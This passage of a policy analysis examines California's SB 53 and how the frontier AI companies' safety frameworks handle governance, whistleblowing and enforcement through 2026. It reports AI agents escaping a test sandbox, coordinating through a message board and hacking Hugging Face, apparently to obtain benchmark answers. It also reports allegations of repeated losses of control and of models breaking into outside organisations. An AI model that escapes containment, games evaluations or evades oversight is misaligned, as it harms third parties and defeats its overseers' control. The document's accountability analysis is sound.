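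This definition probably leaves out most of a company's staff. SB 53 protects an engineer who tests whether a model can help make biological weapons, but not a billing employee who learns that the company skipped those tests, although other employment laws may help that employee. Anthropic has proposed a federal rule that would bar developers from punishing any employee for raising concerns about violations of the developer's framework.

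The statute also requires large developers to run an internal process through which the protected employees can report the same two kinds of concern anonymously and in good faith. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and any action it has taken, so the process has to let it reply to someone it cannot identify. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report.

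SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million doesn't cover failure to run this process. But a company that promises an anonymous channel in its framework and doesn't provide one has failed to comply with its framework, and the penalty applies to that. Whistleblower wording in a framework can therefore have a legal effect even if the law already requires the same channel.

### Who decides on a release, and who can stop it

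None of the four companies' later public texts is clearer about who approves a release than an earlier document from the same company.

| Company | Earlier document | Later document |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | RSP 2.2: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide | FCF: Anthropic's public summaries name nobody |
| OpenAI | PF version 2: the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision | FGF: OpenAI refers readers to the PF |
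| Google | FSF 2.0: Google names three internal councils that could approve its response to a dangerous model | FSF 3.1: "the appropriate governance function" decides |
| xAI | RMF: unnamed "risk owners" mitigate risks | FAIF of June 2026: nobody named for releases |

Under RSP 2.2, Anthropic had to share a decision to deploy with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it didn't need their approval. The Trust has since gained powers over outside reviews, and version 3.2 made regular briefings to the Trust a formal requirement. The Trust can also elect board members and, over time, appoint a majority of them, according to the transparency page that Anthropic (2026) updated in July. It could therefore influence releases through its choice of directors, even when it has no vote on a particular model.

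The Trust's power over board seats comes from Anthropic's corporate structure, while the other arrangements belong to the voluntary framework. SB 53 requires the FCF to describe governance, but Anthropic's two summaries of it cover only risks, tiers, mitigations, weight security and incidents. If the FCF does not include the role of Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic could abolish the position without breaching the FCF.

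The FGF is more precise about which OpenAI company is legally responsible than about who makes decisions. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53. OpenAI Ireland Limited provides OpenAI's models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code of Practice. Its board of directors oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes", but the FGF doesn't explain whether the Irish directors could stop a release in Europe that executives in California had approved.

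The FGF requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, informed by recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts, "as available and appropriate". It does not identify who accepts the justification. That information is in Appendix B of the PF, under which the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and the board may reverse it. If the appendix is not part of OpenAI's legal framework, the company has met the governance requirement mostly by stating that it has suitable structures.

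Google added a governance section in FSF 3.1. The GovAI researcher's review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls it "thin". Google writes that it allocates responsibilities across the organization and has escalation procedures, but it doesn't say who makes particular decisions, what steps an escalation follows, who could stop a release or how it would settle a dispute between teams. The criticism is fair, since Google named councils in 2025 and evidently could have done so again. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* also says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. The institute recommends that the company appoint an executive risk officer and arrange independent audits.

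xAI's governance passage grew slightly for California and then shrank. In August, xAI (2025) had a section called "Responsibility for Risks", in which it made risk owners responsible for mitigating the risks they identified. In December, xAI (2025) renamed the section "Governance Approach" and required these people to carry out periodic audits "to enforce framework implementation" and to watch for critical incidents. They would apparently have audited their own work, but the audits were at least a specific task that xAI could fail to perform.

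The June framework no longer mentions the audits. Its governance section has two sentences, in which xAI (2026) refers to "internal governance structures and practices designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws" and to continuing legal and compliance reviews. Both sentences match the opening of OpenAI's governance section almost word for word, apart from the names of the company and the framework. OpenAI's section also states which legal entity is responsible under which law, which xAI's does not.

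A sentence like this does little to meet SB 53's requirement that a company describe the practices that ensure it follows its framework. The Attorney General could argue that a promise to have practices designed to meet the law does not describe any practices. However, the law sets no minimum level of detail, and xAI could reply that compliance reviews are a practice. Stelling and colleagues called the 2025 policies "limited as accountability functions" because their commitments were vague, and the same objection applies to Google's and xAI's 2026 governance sections.

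Whether a company stops a release also depends on how it handles disagreement among staff. A safety team might believe a model has crossed a threshold while the product team wants to release it the next day. Google and OpenAI would presumably use an internal procedure, but neither describes one in its legal text. SB 53's anonymous channel would help only if the disagreement concerned a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. Even then, the company would not have to give the reporter a first update until weeks after the release.

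### Who controls changes to the framework

OpenAI gives the most detail about how it updates its framework. The Safety Advisory Group, the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership can all propose an update to the FGF. The legal department then works with other staff to oversee the process and decide which updates are necessary. It also considers the factors that shape the framework's yearly assessment, such as new regulatory guidance, changes in model capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry.

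Putting lawyers in charge of a document that exists to satisfy laws makes sense. But if safety staff propose a stricter threshold, the legal department, whose job includes limiting the company's liability, judges whether the framework needs it. OpenAI does not explain how the two would settle a disagreement.

OpenAI presents material updates to the FGF "for oversight" to the board of OpenAI Ireland and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. SB 53 does not require this step. The FGF does not give either group a vote or specify whether they see an update before it takes effect. OpenAI also records material changes and the reasons for them in a changelog. SB 53 already requires it to publish both within 30 days, so the changelog adds only a format.

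Anthropic's board had to approve changes to RSP 2.2 after consulting the Trust. There is no comparable public account of how changes to the FCF are approved, although its contents may already have changed. Anthropic's December announcement of the FCF did not list harmful manipulation among the risks covered, but its transparency page did in July 2026. Either Anthropic added the risk after December, which was probably a material modification requiring a public justification within 30 days, or the first summary was incomplete.

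xAI has never named anyone who approves changes to its framework. In December it promised updates before major new capabilities and in response to incidents. In June it replaced this with a promise to review the framework "periodically", which is looser than the yearly review that SB 53 requires.

### The whistleblower wording

| Document | Wording on employees' concerns | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 2.2 | Staff can anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of breaches | Present, with a separate policy |
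| OpenAI, PF version 2 | Staff can report breaches under the company's Raising Concerns Policy | Pointer |
| xAI, RMF (August 2025) | xAI "will allow" anonymous reports of breaches and protect staff from retaliation | Present |
| xAI, FAIF (December 2025) | xAI "allow[s]" the same reports, with the same protection | Present |
| OpenAI, FGF (May 2026) | "Employee escalation" as a way to detect incidents | Absent |
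| xAI, FAIF (June 2026) | "Employee escalation" as a way to detect incidents | Absent |

The FGF has no whistleblower provision and does not mention retaliation, anonymous reports or OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy. The closest it comes is listing "employee escalation" among the ways to detect incidents, along with automated monitoring and press reports. This omission does not violate SB 53, because the law does not require frameworks to cover whistleblower protection. However, it means the Attorney General could not treat a poor reporting channel at OpenAI as a breach of the FGF.

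xAI promised anonymous reporting 40 days before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, so it did not write the passage to comply with the enacted law. In December it changed "will allow" to "allow", two days before large developers needed such a channel. This suggests that xAI had set one up in the meantime, but it could also be a routine edit.

The December promise was broader than the law in one respect. It covered "xAI employees" in general, so billing staff could use the channel as well as safety testers. From 1 January 2026 the promise was also part of the document that xAI presented as its SB 53 framework, which made it potentially enforceable. xAI had a possible defence, because the promise appears in a list of types of information that the company "may publish".

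In both 2025 documents, xAI said its employees have whistleblower protections that enable them to raise "imminent threats to public safety" with government agencies. These protections come from the law, and xAI described them narrowly. SB 53 also protects a safety employee who reports a violation of the act when no threat is imminent.

xAI deleted both sentences in June 2026. It still mentions "(anonymous) reporting channels", but only as something that monitoring after a model's release may include, next to feedback from users. That context suggests a channel for the public. xAI's safety employees keep their statutory rights and their statutory channel, while other staff have lost a written promise.

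The deletion came 19 days after Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported a lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer. Kim alleges that he repeatedly complained to supervisors that xAI was not prioritising safety, and that the company fired him in September 2025, before he could give a planned presentation on safety to its leaders. No public evidence connects the lawsuit to the deletion. xAI took other passages from OpenAI's FGF, which has no whistleblower provision, so a simpler explanation is that xAI was following that document.

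The case shows the limits of both kinds of protection. At the time of the alleged firing, SB 53 was not yet in force, and xAI's promise against retaliation was voluntary. That promise concerned anonymous reports that xAI had broken its framework, whereas Kim says he complained to his supervisors. Even today, an engineer in a similar position would have to show that the job included assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and that the complaint was about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. A general complaint that a company neglects safety might not qualify.

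### The reporting policies that companies have published

OpenAI and Anthropic have published their procedures for handling reports separately from their frameworks. OpenAI published its procedure in October 2024, after a series of scandals that year, and Anthropic in December 2025, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish these policies, found that Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published theirs only in fragments or not at all. Outsiders therefore have neither a full policy from Google or xAI nor a useful description in either company's current framework.

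Anthropic's policy covers suspected breaches of the RSP. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, and research partners and organisations that evaluate its models can apparently use the channel too. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer or, if they concern that officer's behaviour, to Anthropic's president. Anthropic also commits to checking compliance with the policy through monitoring and internal and external reviews, which AIWI describes as a first among frontier AI companies.

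Under RSP 2.2, this route had a weakness because the Responsible Scaling Officer was one of the two people who decided whether a model was safe enough to release. Someone who thought a release had broken the policy would therefore have reported it to a person who had approved the release, unless the report was specifically about that person's conduct. SB 53's quarterly reports to directors reduce this problem, but only for concerns the statute covers.

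AIWI credits Anthropic with being the first to publish its policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That is only partly convincing, because the policy appeared two weeks before SB 53 began requiring large developers to have an anonymous channel. But SB 53 does not require a company to publish its procedure, so Anthropic went further than the law required.

The larger problem is that the policy is tied to the voluntary framework. SB 53 requires an anonymous route for reporting violations of the act, which include failures to comply with the FCF. Anthropic's transparency page lists three channels: an emergency system for potentially harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel "specifically" for breaches of the RSP. An employee who found that Anthropic had skipped an assessment required only by the FCF would not know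 from this page how to report it anonymously. Anthropic may well have such a route, since AIWI notes that unpublished policies cover other kinds of misconduct, but the published policy does not show that Anthropic meets SB 53's requirement.

Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026 and published the new version on 24 March. The revision added reporting channels, let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach, and aligned the policy with RSP 3.0. The informal option could be useful because employees who are unsure how to interpret a vague commitment can ask before making an accusation.

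Assessments so far have covered whether policies exist and what they include more than how well they work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), published the month before Anthropic released its policy, found no public policy at several companies. A related survey, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), listed breaches of the public safety framework and misleading statements to regulators among the things a policy might cover. Four companies answered that they explicitly protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, without requiring certainty. These answers are self-reported. As of December, AIWI had not yet published its planned evaluation of the quality of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies.

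According to figures cited by AIWI, 75 percent of successful whistleblowers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021 had first reported internally, as had the people in 95 percent of the retaliation cases the agency documented. The figures cover different groups, and retaliation naturally falls mostly on people whose employer knows about their complaint. They still suggest that an internal channel can expose the people who use it to retaliation, so its quality matters. AIWI recommends that companies publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous and how often the people who report suffer retaliation. Anthropic had shared some usage figures informally by December 2025, but no company had committed to publishing them regularly.

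### New duties, restated law and existing practice

Few of the governance additions created a new duty for the company. The clearest examples of those that did are xAI's periodic audits, which lasted six months, and OpenAI's promise to present material changes to two groups of directors.

OpenAI's changelog deadline and yearly assessment restate the law. OpenAI and xAI also restate it when they promise governance designed to meet legal requirements, since they would have to meet those requirements anyway. OpenAI's division of responsibilities between its American and Irish companies mainly records how it has organised itself to comply, but it is useful because it identifies which company must answer to each regulator.

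Google's governance section appears to describe existing practice, in less detail than Google gave in 2025. Anthropic's anonymous channel was also an existing practice, because the company had promised one in its RSP well before SB 53. xAI's anonymous reporting is harder to classify. xAI promised it in August 2025, and SB 53 gave the promise legal force in January 2026. xAI withdrew the promise in June, which it could do while keeping the narrower channel that the law requires.

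## February to December 2026: whether the reused commitments were enforced

The first public dispute over whether a company had broken its framework began less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that day that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework (PF). OpenAI was more cautious in the system card, writing that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold but would treat it as High, "activating the associated safeguards".

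### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

For a model with High cyber capability, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had deployed GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

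OpenAI replied that these safeguards are needed only if High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the PF's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card. According to Nolan, OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, to conclude that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

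Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, objected that the documents did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not rule out the autonomy it said was missing, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group also argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

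OpenAI's reading has a sensible rationale, because a model that can hack but can't follow a long plan is less likely to succeed in working against its developer. OpenAI's handling of uncertainty is harder to defend. When it lacked definitive evidence about the model's hacking ability, it assumed the worse case. It also lacked a definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but relied on indirect tests to conclude that a safeguard was unnecessary.

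The dispute matters under SB 53 because the PF was probably OpenAI's legal framework at the time. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI failed to comply with its framework, and a sincere belief in its own reading would not excuse it. But a court would first have to decide what the clause meant, and its ambiguity would help OpenAI.

If the condition about autonomy was new, OpenAI had arguably made a material modification to its framework and had until 7 March to publish the modified text with a justification. It left the PF unchanged and put the condition in the system card. If a court accepted this as a clarification rather than a modification, a company could narrow a commitment on the day it would otherwise have broken it.

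The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing California's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It does not appear to have taken any public action over GPT-5.3-Codex since.

OpenAI left the disputed clause out of the Frontier Governance Framework (FGF), its SB 53 framework since 28 May. The Attorney General could presumably still act on what OpenAI did before that date, but a similar deployment today would break the FGF only if it violated the more general rules on acceptable risk.

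### The complaint about missing risk tiers

In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times during the year, this time basing its accusation on the FGF. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not published FGF risk tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under the PF, which has no loss-of-control category. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53 and called the PF "the foundation" of its approach.

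The FGF is looser than Forlini's description of it as a promise to give each new model a tier in four risk categories, with safeguards that depend on the tier. OpenAI defined no tiers for harmful manipulation, attached no safeguards to the tiers in the other categories, and uses tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". Readers can also infer Astra's cyber risk tier from its Critical rating under the PF.

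The complaint is stronger on loss of control. OpenAI writes in the FGF that it currently estimates the probability and severity of this risk and documents the results of its assessments in its transparency reports. SB 53 requires a summary of them in those reports. If OpenAI published nothing about loss of control, it either skipped an assessment that the FGF describes or left the results out of its summary, and either could be a violation. OpenAI could answer that tests of deception or autonomy under other headings also cover loss of control.

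OpenAI removed many specific commitments when it wrote the FGF, but it also added loss of control, which gave critics something new to check. The Attorney General has not publicly taken up this complaint either.

### Whether the FGF covered models in testing

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for the benchmark's solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

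The FGF's risk process applies to OpenAI's external deployments and "in some cases" to internal ones, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. Escaping a test environment is a clear example of such a risk, but OpenAI could argue that a model under evaluation isn't deployed at all.

The answer may also differ between the models. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), OpenAI said they included GPT-5.6 and a more capable unreleased model. GPT-5.6 had been available in preview since June, so the risk process, read literally, covered it wherever OpenAI ran it. The process covered the unreleased model only if its test was one of the internal cases that OpenAI doesn't specify, so on paper the more capable model had weaker protection.

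The FGF's security chapter does not have the same restriction. In it, OpenAI writes that it runs models in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default", meaning it limits their outgoing network connections, and that it continuously monitors its environments. Both statements plausibly apply to tests. However, OpenAI did have a sandbox, and in the first statement it does not promise that the sandbox's restrictions will hold. To prove a breach, the Attorney General would need to show that OpenAI left connections open by default or did not monitor the tests as it described.

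The incident also revived the dispute over the PF's misalignment clause. On 25 July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. About 1,200 agents communicated through a message board they had found, and about 700 of them joined the attack, but OpenAI could again argue that a test is not a deployment. By then the PF was probably no longer enforceable under SB 53.

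California officials have addressed the narrower question of whether OpenAI had to report the attack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. This is partly because legislators in 2025 limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm, as an analysis for the California Assembly explains. Deceptive behaviour by a model can also be reportable, but not if it happens in an evaluation.

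Snow's answer does not settle whether OpenAI followed the FGF, because a company can break its framework without causing a reportable incident. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The Office of Emergency Services may know more than the public, because it receives summaries, confidential by law, of companies' assessments of risk from internal use. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* mentions an annual anonymised report from the office, but that report may omit an attack that was not reportable.

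Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations during tests, and here too the scope of the commitments is unclear. Anthropic has not said in its public summaries of its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) whether the framework covers models in testing.

No company appears to have revised its legal framework in response to these incidents. On 4 September, the only change ConductAtlas recorded to the FGF's web page was that OpenAI had replaced a link to an article about the Hugging Face incident with a link to its safety overview of Astra. The stricter controls that OpenAI published in November do not appear to be part of the FGF. If they are not, OpenAI could abandon them without breaching its SB 53 framework.

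### OpenAI's request to extend SB 53

On 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer praised the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois and warned against adding to them. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) supported published frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, but wrote that states should guard against "mission creep" and leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

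Five weeks later, in a LinkedIn post on 21 August, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The amendment would require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or gaining access to confidential information. It would also set stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

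These positions are compatible if the company does the monitoring and the state only requires it. But the request would fill a gap that OpenAI had left in its own framework. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so OpenAI could have created an enforceable commitment without waiting for legislators by extending the FGF's risk process to every model in training or testing.

OpenAI probably prefers a law because its competitors would then face security costs similar to its own. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company as saying that stricter security for training and evaluation had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells systems for controlling AI, warned that such costs could become a "moat" that protects established developers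 from smaller ones, although he accepted that the safeguards might still be necessary.

The moat argument depends on which companies would have to comply. An amendment covering only large frontier developers would apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which can better afford monitoring. It would be a more serious obstacle if California extended it to smaller developers. OpenAI had argued in 2025 that early-stage companies often cannot absorb the costs of regulation.

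California does not appear to have amended SB 53 in this way by December 2026. Governor Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". State agencies also do not appear to have issued guidance on how specific a framework must be. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November report on implementing SB 53, treats the necessary level of detail as a choice that California still has to make. It also urges the state to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. These recommendations come from outside the state government, although one of the report's authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

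### California sues OpenAI

In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. On 1 October, his office said it had served OpenAI an investigative subpoena in a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), Bonta said that developers have a legal responsibility to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks "either during model testing and development" or after release. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reported that the Federal Trade Commission and a coalition of 15 state attorneys general were also seeking information.

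Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he also alleges OpenAI assured the public it tested its agents under strict controls while it ignored or missed earlier signs that they were escaping.

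Besides the attack on Hugging Face, the complaint alleges, according to IBTimes UK, that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. In one case, on 20 September, an agent reached an outside chatbot during a training run. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stopped it. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has been open about its efforts to fix the problem.

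Press accounts name two legal grounds, public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law, and do not mention SB 53. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) explains that the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices. The Attorney General could in principle use a violation of SB 53 to show that a practice was unlawful, but neither ground requires him to prove that OpenAI broke its own framework. This helps him, because it is doubtful that the FGF's risk process covered the tests. The choice of defendants is also weak evidence that he did not base the case on SB 53. IBTimes UK names them as the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, whereas the FGF makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with SB 53.

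Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant per violation, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, but it could count them differently. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court order he seeks probably matters more, because it would require monitoring systems and secure test environments.

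The lawsuit could still affect how companies divide their promises between documents. Bonta claims that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A court that accepted this argument could also apply it to promises in a voluntary framework. A company that kept its strongest commitments out of its SB 53 framework would then avoid SB 53 penalties for breaking them, but could still face a claim that it had misled the public. The Attorney General would have to show deception, which is harder than showing that the company broke its own rule.

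Bonta has also said his office is expanding its expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. As of December, there was no public record of a penalty under SB 53 for breaking a framework.

### What outside audits could find

SB 53 lets companies decide whether to use outside auditors and requires them only to disclose their approach. New York's RAISE Act does the same, since legislators removed an audit requirement from the final text. Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, requires independent audits from 2028. A Michigan bill would impose a similar requirement but is not close to approval, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

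An audit would help most with facts that only the company can see. Outsiders don't know, for example, whether OpenAI has written the justifications that the FGF requires for accepting a model's risks. The table shows what an auditor could and could not establish from four passages, if OpenAI also used the FGF to comply with Illinois law.

| Commitment in the FGF | What an auditor could establish | What would remain OpenAI's judgement |
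|---|---|---|
| Document why a model's risks are acceptable | Whether OpenAI wrote a justification, and what evidence it used | How much risk is acceptable |
| Use "appropriate safety margins" | Whether OpenAI applied a margin, and its size | How large the margin should be |
| Apply the risk process "in some cases" of internal use | Which cases OpenAI chose | Whether it should have included others |
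| Restrict outgoing connections by default | How OpenAI configured its test environments | Which exceptions to allow |

An auditor could also expose an unclear rule early. Anyone checking the PF's misalignment clause in January 2026 would have had to ask whether it applied to every model with High cyber capability or only to those with long-range autonomy. OpenAI would then have had to answer before it had a finished model ready for release.

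An audit's value also depends on what the auditor may examine. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate what its agents had done. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether the company had responded properly. An auditor with the same restrictions could describe an incident in detail without determining whether the company had followed its framework.

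Even with full access, an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework has to accept the company's wording. A company that promises "appropriate" safeguards is more likely to pass than one that promises a specific safeguard and installs it late, so mandatory audits could encourage companies to write vague commitments. The audits that legislators cut from SB 53 in 2025 would have reduced this problem, because auditors would also have judged whether the framework was clear enough.
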